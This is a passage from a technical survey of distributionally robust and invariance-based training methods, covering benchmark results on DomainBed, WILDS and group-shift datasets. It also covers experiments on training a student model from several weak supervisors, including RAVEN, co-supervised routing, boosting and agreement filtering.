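Regret isn't always the better choice. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, one predictor has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 on two sources, and a second has a risk just above 0.5 on the first source and 0.4 on the second. A third has risks of 0 and 1, so the first two have regrets of at least 0.5 on the first source. Minimizing the largest regret selects the first predictor because its largest regret is slightly lower, although the second predictor is far better on the second source. Ordinary DRO selects the second predictor, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice.

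Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) used a similar idea earlier, in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, to train one language model that predicts text well on every topic. When they minimized the ordinary loss on the worst topics, training concentrated almost entirely on inherently unpredictable ones, such as long news stories. They therefore subtracted an estimate of each topic's entropy, obtained by fitting a simple model of word pairs to that topic. When the training text was 10% restaurant and business reviews and 90% news, their full method lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on reviews by 5.5 points, from 43 with ordinary training. A model trained only on reviews scored 32.

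### Estimating the floor without clean labels

Oren and colleagues point out that the entropy estimates can all be off by the same constant without harm, so a developer needs only the differences between supervisors' noise floors. One way to estimate these is to train a separate student on each supervisor's labels and measure its loss on held-out labels from the same supervisor. This requires no clean labels, but it does require one extra model per supervisor. The training loss is not a usable substitute, because a large student can memorize the labels and make every floor look like zero.

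Errors in these estimates move the student furthest, relative to the distance between the supervisors, when the supervisors nearly agree. By the formula above, an error of $\delta$ in the difference between two floors moves the student by $\delta/(2D)$ of that distance. If $D=1$, an error of 0.1 moves the student by 5% of the distance. If $D=0.1$, the same error moves it by half the distance, which takes it to one of the supervisors, though the two are then close together.

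Asking a supervisor to label the same items twice would be cheaper. For numerical scores with independent noise, the average squared difference between the two rounds is twice the noise variance. But this method misses errors that the supervisor repeats and the student can't predict, which raise the floor as much as random noise does.

Wang and colleagues avoid estimating the floor altogether. They maximize the smallest reward across the sources, where the reward is the improvement over a student that always outputs zero:

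$$\mathbb E[y_e^2]-\mathbb E[(y_e-f)^2]=2\,\mathbb E[f y_e]-\mathbb E[f^2]$$

Unbiased noise appears in both terms on the left and cancels. The solution is the weighted average of the sources' predictable parts that lies closest to zero. This extends Meinshausen and Bühlmann's maximin method to nonlinear models. The reward version is also easier to combine with prior knowledge. If a developer has reason to restrict the weights to a convex set, it remains a standard quadratic program, whereas minimizing regret becomes NP-hard in general.

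The drawback is a bias toward supervisors whose scores are too close to zero. In the earlier example, where one supervisor gives the correct score $a$ and the other gives $0.5a$, the point closest to zero is $0.5a$. The student therefore copies the less competent supervisor and has an error of 0.25, while pooling or minimizing regret gives $0.75a$ and an error of 0.06.

Removing the noise floor doesn't show which supervisors are accurate. A supervisor who guesses at random has a high noise floor, and the predictable part of their scores is zero. If this supervisor is paired with a good one and both give numerical scores, minimizing regret still puts the student halfway between the good supervisor's scores and zero, as equal-weight pooling does. To give the guesser less weight, a developer would need to estimate the supervisors' accuracy, either from clean labels or from agreement between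 supervisors under strong assumptions.

### Recent work on noisy labels and group robustness

Much of the newer work addresses the related problem of training without group labels. Many methods for this give more weight to examples with high loss, since these may be the rare cases where a shortcut fails, but mislabelled examples also have high loss. In a test on synthetic data in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), one such method, JTT, mainly gave extra weight to the mislabelled examples and memorized them. The paper's alternative allows only groups with a simple description in terms of the input, which excludes randomly scattered errors. It had better worst-group performance than JTT on Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs with added random label noise. The restriction wouldn't help group DRO with a noisy supervisor, because "everything this supervisor labelled" is a group that the developer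 has already defined.

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, distinguish noise that affects all examples equally from noise concentrated in minority groups. They test a method built for noisy labels, which corrects labels from nearby examples before retraining the last layer. They find that it works well with evenly spread noise if the rest of the network was trained on clean labels, but much worse when the noise is concentrated in minority groups, even at a moderate overall level. A careless supervisor who labels mostly one kind of item would create this concentrated noise.

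Their own method weights examples without using the training loss. It measures how much the training data would have to change to match a small reference set, where only examples with the same label can be matched. Examples that fit the reference set poorly get less weight, and an ordinary training run then uses these weights. Jo and colleagues report the best worst-group accuracy on standard benchmarks under both kinds of noise. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also learns weights for individual examples, and nearly all the mislabelled minority examples get weights close to zero. Its worst-group accuracy falls only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the data to be reweighted are wrong.

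Both methods depend on a smaller set with group annotations. Jo and colleagues assume that its labels are correct, and the 2025 paper recommends spending more of a limited annotation budget on the quality of this set. In weak supervision, this means obtaining clean labels, which a developer could also use to measure each supervisor's accuracy directly.

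## How invariance methods fare on real data

Most tests of these methods on real data use environments that differ in location, visual style or population but all have reliable labels. IRM has rarely beaten pooled training on these benchmarks. Group DRO has beaten it mainly when researchers could mark the examples where a shortcut predicts the wrong label.

### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty algorithms for *domain generalization*, which means training on several environments to do well on a new one. The papers used different networks and ways of choosing settings, so their results were hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested nine algorithms under identical conditions using the DomainBed software suite.

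The suite has seven image datasets. Two contain handwritten digits, coloured in one and rotated in the other. The other five contain more ordinary images, such as photographs and artwork (PACS) or wildlife photographs from cameras in different places (Terra Incognita). For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid each environment in turn, trained on the rest and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and hidden environment, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. The table gives average accuracy with settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments.

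| Dataset | Pooled training | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 84.1% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 66.6% | 66.9% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 35.7% | 33.7% |
| Average | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% |

The best average of all nine algorithms was 67.2%, 0.2 points above pooled training. IRM and group DRO averaged slightly below pooled training, but most of the difference comes from DomainNet. On the other six datasets, pooled training averages 71.3%, IRM 71.1% and group DRO 70.9%. The first release of DomainBed did not include V-REx, but its results on four image benchmarks in the risk extrapolation paper were also within a point of pooled training.

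Pooled training also beat the best previously published result on four of the datasets, including Office-Home, where it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that these gains came from a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning. They note that some of the competing algorithms might improve with the same techniques.

### WILDS and data balancing

In 2021, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released WILDS, a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in practice. Its own comparison of methods was small, covering four methods and five datasets according to *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The WILDS datasets had more influence than this comparison, particularly CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. The groups in CivilComments depend on whether a comment mentions an identity, such as a religion.

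In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), including two of the inventors of IRM, asked whether group DRO was necessary. They used CivilComments, Waterbirds, the celebrity photographs (CelebA) and MultiNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Their simplest alternative, subsampling, discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest, then trains in the ordinary way. Another alternative, reweighting, keeps all the data but samples each group equally often. They tried 50 settings for each method on each dataset. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

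| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO has the highest average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Subsampling is also more than seven times as fast per pass through the data.

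Idrissi and colleagues tuned pooled training to reach 85.5% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% in the original group DRO experiments. Part of group DRO's early advantage therefore came from a weak baseline, although the tuning required group labels on the validation data.

### Where group DRO wins

In MultiNLI, the shortcut is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence. About 76% of the sentence pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest. But only 7% of all pairs contain one, so a model still has to learn other features to do well. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for such a mild shortcut. Subsampling would keep about 9,100 of 206,000 training pairs, whereas group DRO can use them all and give more weight only to the groups where the model's loss is high.

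Yang and colleagues ran a larger comparison, training more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, four of which were also in the previous comparison. The results below are worst-group accuracies. The methods had group information in training, and the researchers chose settings using the test set, so these results show roughly the best each method could do.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
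|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 62.6% | 69.1% | 66.8% | 63.7% |
| IRM | 63.0% | 74.5% | 63.6% | 63.2% |
| Group DRO | 89.0% | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.6% |
| Reweighting | 89.7% | 86.9% | 68.8% | 72.5% |

IRM had the same information about the shortcuts as group DRO, but it clearly outperformed pooled training only on Waterbirds. Group DRO outperformed pooled training on all four datasets, by between 7 and 26 points. It again clearly outperformed reweighting only on MultiNLI.

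Along with these gains, group DRO lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.1% to 91.4%. The lowest precision for any class, meaning the share of predictions of that class that are correct, fell from 76.4% to 61.5%. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off on other datasets and warn against judging a method by worst-group accuracy alone.

Group DRO also needs strong regularization, as Sagawa and colleagues found. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with weak regularization, group DRO's average worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points, while subsampling's fell by 1.5.

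When the groups were unknown, Yang and colleagues ran group DRO with the classes as its groups. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 64.5% across the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for pooled training. More than half of that gain came from one collection of chest X-rays, where pooled training did poorly on the rarer class. None of the algorithms helped much when the test data contained kinds of examples absent from training, such as new breeds of a familiar animal.

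### Why pooled training is hard to beat

One explanation is that pretrained networks have good features. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues' subsampling kept only 224 of the 4,795 training images and still gave the best result. A network could hardly learn to recognize birds from 224 images alone, so most of the features it needed must have come from pretraining.

Yang and colleagues tested this more directly by separating a network's features from its final classifier. On datasets with spurious correlations, keeping the features from pooled training and fitting the classifier to balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points. Learning the features from balanced data lowered it by 0.3 points. Pooled training had therefore already produced the features needed to avoid the shortcut, but the classifier gave them too little weight. This leaves little for IRM to add, since it is meant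 to find better features. The explanation does not cover datasets where some kinds of example were merely rare. On those, rebalancing the features helped a little, but rebalancing the classifier did not.

Better pretraining can do as much as a robust training method. With one type of image network, pooled training scored 51.2% on the worst group of Waterbirds after pretraining on 1.2 million images, 69.9% after 14 million and 82.7% after 3.6 billion. Data quantity isn't the only factor, since the same type of network scored only 40.4% after OpenAI's pretraining on 400 million captioned images. Pretraining also complicates the DomainBed results. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticizes the benchmark's protocol for not addressing pretrained weights, which may leak information about a supposedly unseen environment.

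The environments may also be too few or too similar to expose the shortcut. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) illustrates this with Colored MNIST. Adding a third training environment where colour agreed with the label 70% of the time did little to improve accuracy in the test environment where the relation was reversed. When the added environment also had the reversed relation, accuracy in the worst environment came much closer to the median. This helped the baseline algorithms in general, so the choice of environments mattered more than the choice of method.

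*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) contrasts Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds with DomainBed's photographs. Each of the first three datasets has a simple shortcut whose strength varies a great deal, which suits methods that use group information. The shifts in DomainBed's photographs are subtler and involve many features at once. Even with a simple shortcut, the choice of method can matter less as data increases. On the paper's coloured-digit task, IRM beat pooled training by 3 points with 500 training examples (72% versus 69%) and by 1 point with 2,000 (91% versus 90%).

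In *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025) describe a paradox in which finding the spurious features requires good environments, but defining good environments requires knowing which features are spurious. Their method learns how to transform the training inputs, for example by changing backgrounds, and treats each transformation as an environment. They report better worst-case accuracy for versions of IRM, V-REx and group DRO. But someone still has to choose the family of transformations, and each transformation must leave the correct label unchanged.

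### Shortcuts that still work in the test

A benchmark can also fail to penalize a student for using a shortcut. In Colored MNIST, a student that follows shape is right 75% of the time, and one that follows colour is right whenever colour agrees with the label. The student that follows colour therefore scores lower only if colour agrees with fewer than 75% of the test labels. If colour agreed with 78% of them, that student would score higher, even though colour had become less reliable than in training.

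Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks are poor tests of whether a method removes shortcuts. On these benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data like the training data are usually also more accurate in the new environment, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Some researchers have taken this as a sign that spurious correlations do little harm in practice. Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that the pattern disappears when these conditions hold. A benchmark that shows the pattern therefore doesn't meet the conditions.

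Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that researchers found accuracy on the line in most of the leading datasets they examined, including datasets from both DomainBed and WILDS. The article contrasts these with a medical case in which a model learned to detect collapsed lungs partly by looking for chest tubes, which doctors insert only after making the diagnosis. Such a model would fail on the patients who still need a diagnosis. The article also reports the researchers' advice not to average results across datasets, since an average can hide important differences. DomainNet's effect on the DomainBed averages is an example.

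Part of the problem may be how researchers summarize the test data. In a follow-up, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for coherent subsets where the pattern reverses, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. Some of the subsets they found made up more than half of the test set. A search for reversals will probably find some by chance, but subsets this large are harder to dismiss as chance.

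This criticism weakens the DomainBed results as evidence against IRM, but it is not evidence that IRM works. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CelebA, where the shortcut clearly harms the worst group, IRM gained only 0.4 points, while group DRO gained 26.

### Language models and other recent tests

The MultiNLI and CivilComments results come from fine-tuning BERT, a 2018 language model. On both tasks, IRM did slightly worse than pooled training, and group DRO did considerably better. BERT is much smaller than current language models, so these results are weak evidence about modern students.

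Larger models still rely on shortcuts. On a benchmark of spurious correlations in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), the best vision-language model tested scored only 37.9%. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studies a case closer to weak supervision, reward models that judge answers to questions about images. These models learned text-only shortcuts that worked on data like the training data but failed elsewhere. The paper's training algorithm raised average accuracy on six unfamiliar kinds of data from 68.1% to 78.5%. The algorithm targets a shortcut that the researchers had already identified, so the gain doesn't show that a general invariance penalty would have found that shortcut.

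Some newer methods make large gains by using unlabelled data from the test environment. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports beating pooled training by 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 on CelebA, though several older methods that used the same kind of data did worse than pooled training. A developer with weak supervisors would often have unlabelled test inputs too. However, the labels in these benchmarks are trustworthy, and unlabelled inputs can't correct an error that every supervisor makes.

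### From trusted labels to weak supervisors

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably gives no information about how images map to labels. A dog is labelled "dog" whether it appears in a cartoon or a photograph. Pooled training therefore fits correct labels in every environment, so it is unsurprising that other methods struggle to improve on it. But if two graders both favour long answers, their labels share a bias, and pooled training has the wrong target. A tie on DomainBed therefore gives little reason to expect the same methods to tie on a panel of supervisors.

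Supervisors also create the kind of test that Salaudeen and colleagues find missing from most benchmarks. A student that copies the supervisors' biases scores better on the training labels but worse on correct labels. In the earlier example of two supervisors who are each right 80% of the time, copying their joint mistakes makes a student agree with them more often and lowers its true accuracy. This can happen even when the inputs don't change, but researchers need correct labels to see it.

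Good pretrained features are less reassuring when the supervisors are weak. A capable student probably has features for the correct answer, but it may also have features for length, tone and whatever else sways the supervisors. Yang and colleagues could correct the final classifier because they could tell from their balanced data which features to trust. A developer could not tell this from biased supervisors' labels, even after balancing them.

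The failures on unfamiliar kinds of examples are more relevant, because developers want students to handle problems that the supervisors could not label. These failures occurred even with reliable labels, so training on unreliable labels is unlikely to prevent them.

Group DRO's successes depend on groups defined by both the correct label and a known shortcut. To repeat those successes, a developer who suspects a length bias would need correct labels to divide both long and short answers into correct and incorrect ones. With enough correct labels, subsampling would often do about as well as group DRO.

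## Training experiments with several weak supervisors

Several research groups have trained a student on labels from more than one weak supervisor. Most use information about who labeled each item to weight the supervisors or to choose one for each item. An invariance method would use that information only in the loss, to learn patterns that hold across all the supervisors' labels.

### Crowd workers as domains

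One of the closest matches to the proposal is in named-entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, organizations and other things in a text. *Crowdsourcing Learning as Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) treated each of 47 crowd workers as a separate domain. The workers had annotated 5,985 sentences, with each worker covering about 359 of them on average, so a typical sentence had about three sets of labels. Experts had labelled the same sentences.

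The workers sometimes made the same mistake. In the sentence "Andrea Ferrigate sprinted to his World Cup win", two of three workers marked "World Cup" as an organization. The third worker and the expert put it in the miscellaneous category, so a majority vote would have been wrong.

Zhang and colleagues' model learns a vector for each worker and uses it to generate some of the weights in a BERT language model. The model can then predict how each worker would label a sentence, so it serves as a set of supervisor simulators. To label new text without any expert examples, Zhang and colleagues average the workers' vectors and use the average as the expert's vector. The table compares this with other methods built on the same network.

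| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Pooled training | 74.36 |
| Majority vote | 75.28 |
| Separate correction for each worker in the output layer | 76.51 |
| Separate correction for each worker in an earlier layer | 76.79 |
| Worker vectors, averaged at test time | 77.95 |

The last figure may be too high. The precision and recall printed beside it imply an F1 of 77.2, which would reduce the lead over the best alternative from 1.2 points to 0.4. The mismatch may arise because the paper reports medians of five runs. The choice of network mattered more than the treatment of workers. In earlier work with an older network, the output-layer correction scored 70.82, less than pooled training scored here.

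Adding a few expert labels helped much more. Zhang and colleagues added expert labels for the most informative 1% of the sentences, about 60, and treated the expert as one more annotator with its own vector. F1 rose to 80.97. A model trained only on those expert labels scored 72.35, and one trained on the expert and crowd labels pooled together scored 74.95. With expert labels for 5% of the sentences, treating the expert as another annotator scored 84.29, training on expert labels alone scored 79.33, and pooling scored 75.94.

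The other methods gained little from the first 60 sentences, so the benefit probably came from learning how the expert differs from the workers. The average of the workers' vectors was apparently a poor estimate of the expert's, which would happen if the workers shared some errors.

The model in this design receives the worker's identity as an input, so it is annotator-aware rather than annotator-invariant. The experiment shows that differences between annotators contain useful information, but it doesn't test whether an invariance penalty could extract it.

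### One weight per supervisor

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied supervisors that label unfamiliar data. They first trained a small image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. A student model trained on those labels did worse than the classifier on 11 of the 19 kinds.

The RAVEN method learns a weight for each supervisor while training the student. The student trains on a weighted mixture of the supervisors' predictions, with weights that sum to 1. Training alternates between updating the student and updating the weights, both to lower the same loss.

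It is easy to see where this leads. With cross-entropy loss, the loss on a mixture of labels equals the same mixture of the losses on each supervisor's labels. If the weights can't be negative, RAVEN therefore solves the first of these two problems, and group DRO solves the second:

$$\min_f\ \min_{\theta\in\Delta_m}\ \sum_{e=1}^{m}\theta_e R_e(f)\qquad\qquad \min_f\ \max_{q\in\Delta_m}\ \sum_{e=1}^{m}q_e R_e(f)$$

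Here $\theta_e$ is RAVEN's weight on supervisor $e$. RAVEN shifts weight towards the supervisor the student fits best, while group DRO shifts it towards the one it fits worst. In the earlier example of one training step, RAVEN would therefore favour A instead of C.

The student could give the most weight to whichever supervisor happens to resemble it at the start. To avoid this, Jeon and colleagues begin with equal weights and train only on items where all the supervisors agree. After this warm-up, they use all the items and let the weights change. The student usually ends up giving the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it is never trained on ground-truth labels.

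The table gives accuracy on three image datasets where the new data came from different cameras, hospitals or time periods. The supervisors were copies of AlexNet trained from different random seeds.

| Training labels | Wildlife photographs | Tissue samples | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Accuracy of one supervisor) | 43.8% | 66.9% | 26.2% |
| One supervisor | 46.8% | 67.8% | 25.7% |
| Three supervisors, equal weights | 49.4% | 72.2% | 27.5% |
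| Three supervisors, RAVEN | 52.8% | 73.7% | 29.5% |
| Correct labels | 94.8% | 97.9% | 59.7% |

Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN outperforms the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar data, but this is a relative gain in the performance gap recovered (PGR). On the image tasks, average PGR rose from about 10% with equal weights to 16%, while accuracy rose by 1.5 to 3.4 points. PGR can also make small gains look large. On one set of medical questions, RAVEN had a PGR of 43%, although it raised accuracy only from 25.7% to 26.5%, because correct labels would have raised it only to 27.6%.

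More than half of the improvement over a single supervisor came from averaging. Three equally weighted supervisors raised average accuracy on the image tasks by about 3 points, and the warm-up and learned weights added another 2.2. Jeon and colleagues also found that learning separate weights for every item worked less well than learning one weight per supervisor.

The RAVEN experiments also covered preference training. The supervisors learned from comparisons of how helpful chatbot replies were, then labelled comparisons of how harmless replies were. As judged by GPT-4o, the student's win rate was 61.4% with one supervisor, 62.7% with three equally weighted supervisors, 64.0% with RAVEN and 67.0% with human labels.

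Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that supervisors that differ only in their random seeds are not very diverse. In another test, they trained each supervisor on data from different cameras, hospitals or time periods. RAVEN's accuracy averaged 51.2% over the three datasets, compared with 49.4% for equal weights and 84.6% for correct labels. When all the supervisors make the same error, a weighted average with weights that sum to 1 keeps that error in full. Such errors probably account for much of the 33-point gap between RAVEN and correct labels.

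*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong*, a method by Cui and colleagues that also combines several supervisors, performed less consistently in these tests. With supervisors trained on different data, it averaged 50.1%, slightly better than equal weights. But when small language models labelled the sentiment of product reviews, the student was less accurate than its supervisors. Jeon and colleagues used their own implementation of the method, so these results may understate its performance.

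### Sending each item to a specialist

A single weight per supervisor is too crude when each supervisor is reliable in only one field. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) instead chose a supervisor for each item. They divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard photograph dataset, among two, four or eight specialists. With eight specialists, each had learned only 125 classes.

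Their method has four steps:

1. Train the student on labels from a generalist supervisor.
2. For each item, choose the specialist whose answer is closest to the student's current prediction.
3. Discard labels that seem unreliable because the student's own prediction differs too much from them.
4. Train the student on the remaining labels, then repeat with narrower specialists.

With perfect routing, each doubling of the number of specialists raised the accuracy of their labels by more than 5 points. Routing by the student's predictions achieved about two-thirds of that gain. Liu and Alahi report that eight specialists and the filtering step improved PGR by more than 15% over a single generalist. On DomainNet, where each of the six specialists covered one visual style, the improvement was 17% with class labels and 14% with predicted probabilities.

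The same problem would arise with an invariance method here as with the earlier panel of specialists. Routing works because it treats differences between supervisors as differences in expertise. However, the student's predictions determine which labels it receives. If the student has learned a bias from the generalist, step 2 will tend to select specialists with the same bias, and step 3 will tend to discard labels that contradict that bias.

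In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) had a trained student relabel the data and trained a second student on its labels. The second student labelled fewer items correctly, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on the first student's labels. They attribute the drop to overconfidence and to the narrower range of the student's own data.

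In the main experiments, a separate small model supervised each of eight skills, such as mathematics, planning and logical reasoning. Replacing one skill's labels with worse ones, or removing the skill altogether, hardly affected the others. This independence limits the damage that one poor supervisor can do. It also suggests that good supervision of one skill does little to correct errors in another, so a student is unlikely to overcome a supervisor's mistakes on items that no other supervisor labels.

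### Merging labels before training

Other methods combine the supervisors' answers first, so the student never learns who gave which label. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *EnsemW2S*, adapt boosting, a technique that trains models one after another and makes each focus on the previous ones' mistakes. They apply it to individual tokens, the pieces of text that language models predict. Each new supervisor trains mostly on tokens that the earlier ones got wrong. To label a new question, the method averages the supervisors' predictions for each token, with the following weight on supervisor $t$:

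$$\alpha_t=\ln\frac{1-\epsilon_t}{\epsilon_t}-\ln\frac{1-\epsilon_{\text{pre}}}{\epsilon_{\text{pre}}}$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is the supervisor's error rate on the reweighted training tokens, and $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}$ is the same model's error rate before this training. A supervisor that learned nothing from this training therefore gets a weight of zero. If $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}$ is 0.4, a supervisor with an error rate of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.44, and one with an error rate of 0.2 gets 0.98.

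The supervisors learned from correctly labelled easy questions and then labelled hard ones. The student, a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on both. Its accuracy on hard questions was as follows.

| Training data | Science questions (ARC) | Qualitative reasoning (QuaRTz) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct easy labels only | 45.4% | 82.5% | 49.0% |
| With hard labels from one supervisor | 45.4% | 83.3% | 55.9% |
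| With hard labels from the boosted supervisors | 46.7% | 85.7% | 59.7% |
| With correct hard labels | 51.2% | 87.5% | 60.9% |

The boosted supervisors raised accuracy by 1.3, 2.4 and 3.9 points over a single supervisor. The paper's text gives the last gain as 1.17 points, but that is the remaining gap to the student trained on correct labels. On the hard science questions, labels from a single supervisor were no better than having no labels for those questions.

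Boosting reduces shared errors by design, because each new supervisor concentrates on what the earlier ones got wrong. It needs correct labels to find those mistakes, so it can reduce only the errors that appear on the easy questions. If a persuasive kind of wrong answer occurs only on hard questions, none of the supervisors will learn to avoid it.

### Training only where supervisors agree

A simpler use of several supervisors is to discard the items on which they disagree. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, comparing three ways to choose a student's training data from a weak supervisor's labels. The first chose items at random, and the second kept items on which two supervisors agreed. The third used a trust score from a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activations to predict whether a label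 is correct.

The table shows how much of the improvement from training on correct labels each method recovered. This measure uses the untrained student's performance as its baseline, whereas PGR uses the supervisor's.

| Student | Random items | Items with agreement | Items with high trust scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 7 billion parameters | 48.3% | 66.7% | 98.9% |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 12.2% | 39.2% | 95.9% |
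| Qwen3, 4 billion | 75.6% | 60.5% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 86.8% | 75.0% | 101.3% |

Selecting items on which both supervisors agreed helped the two OLMo2 students but harmed the two Qwen3 students. Agreement probably selects easy items, from which a capable student learns little, and items on which both supervisors make the same mistake.

The trust scores did much better, but they required correct labels from another dataset. They also became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. The result fits Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where some information about what is correct helped more than a better way to combine uncertain labels.

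*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement in a more elaborate way to train a model that judges individual steps of biological reasoning. Its weak supervisors include a language model that judges each step with three different kinds of context. Others test whether continuing from a step tends to lead to the correct final answer. For each step, the method measures how much the supervisors agree on that step and on the 20 steps most similar to it. It uses these two scores to sort the steps into four categories, and a step's category determines how it is sampled and used in training.

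Looking at similar steps can show that supervisors often disagree about steps like the one they labelled unanimously. But the second score depends only on how much they agree about the neighbouring steps, not on whether those labels are correct. If all the supervisors accept the same plausible but false kind of argument, its steps will score highly on both measures. The paper's theoretical guarantee excludes this case by assuming that a step's reliability score equals the probability that its label is correct.

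### Supervisors that have learned a shortcut

The experiments so far compare ways to combine supervisors, but they don't isolate a known spurious feature. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) isolate one in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, but with one supervisor at a time. Their datasets include Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird. They varied the share of exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, separately in the supervisor's training data and in the unlabelled data it labelled for the student.

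Let these shares be $\eta_\ell$ and $\eta_u$, and suppose the test data contain equally many ordinary and exceptional items. In the simplest case of their theory, the supervisor and student represent the background in completely different ways and the student has plenty of data. Apart from a common factor, the errors are then

$$\text{supervisor}=p+\left(\tfrac12-\eta_\ell\right)^2 s,\qquad \text{student}=1+(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2 s$$

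where $p\ge2$ grows with the number of background features that the supervisor uses, and $s$ measures how clearly those features separate the two groups. With $p=2$, $s=20$ and $\eta_\ell=0.4$, the supervisor's error is 2.2. The student's error is 1 if its data also contain 40% exceptions, but 2.8 if they contain only 10%. The student is then worse than its supervisor, however many labels it receives.

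By the same formula, if the supervisor learned from data with few exceptions, giving the student more balanced data increases the difference between $\eta_u$ and $\eta_\ell$, and so increases the student's error. In the experiments, the student's advantage over such supervisors did shrink as its own data became more balanced. The likely reason is that these supervisors label exceptions badly, so adding exceptions adds bad labels.

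Group DRO and subsampling succeeded on Waterbirds by giving rare groups more influence. When a weak supervisor provides the labels, the rare examples may have the most errors, so these methods could give more influence to wrong labels. And if several supervisors learned from data with different shares of exceptions, no single mixture of unlabelled data can match all of those shares.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to train the student a second time, using only the items it is most confident about and a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with the supervisor less. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 21% in relative terms. When the supervisor had learned from imbalanced data and the student's data were balanced, the confident items contained fewer exceptions, which brought $\eta_u$ closer to $\eta_\ell$. The second round doesn't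 use correct labels or group labels, but it can't detect errors the student is confident about.

### A variance penalty in preference training

In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) applied a penalty like V-REx's while training a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, and the chatbot then trains to earn high rewards. The researchers worried that the chatbot would collect easy rewards on some data and neglect the rest.

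Their method divides the data into two groups without group labels. A classifier learns to assign each conversation to a group so that the average returns (total rewards) of the groups differ as much as possible. The chatbot then maximizes

$$\text{average return}-\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{return of group 1},\ \text{return of group 2})$$

and the two steps alternate. The method also changes the usual penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, making it stronger on data where returns are already high.

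The table compares versions of the method to standard training with a fixed penalty of this kind. Each number is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost, with GPT-4 as the main judge.

| Version | Harmful requests | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | +14.5 | +22.8 | +16.4 |
| Variance penalty only | +6.7 | +15.4 | +8.4 |
| Adaptive penalty only | +1.0 | +3.9 | +4.9 |

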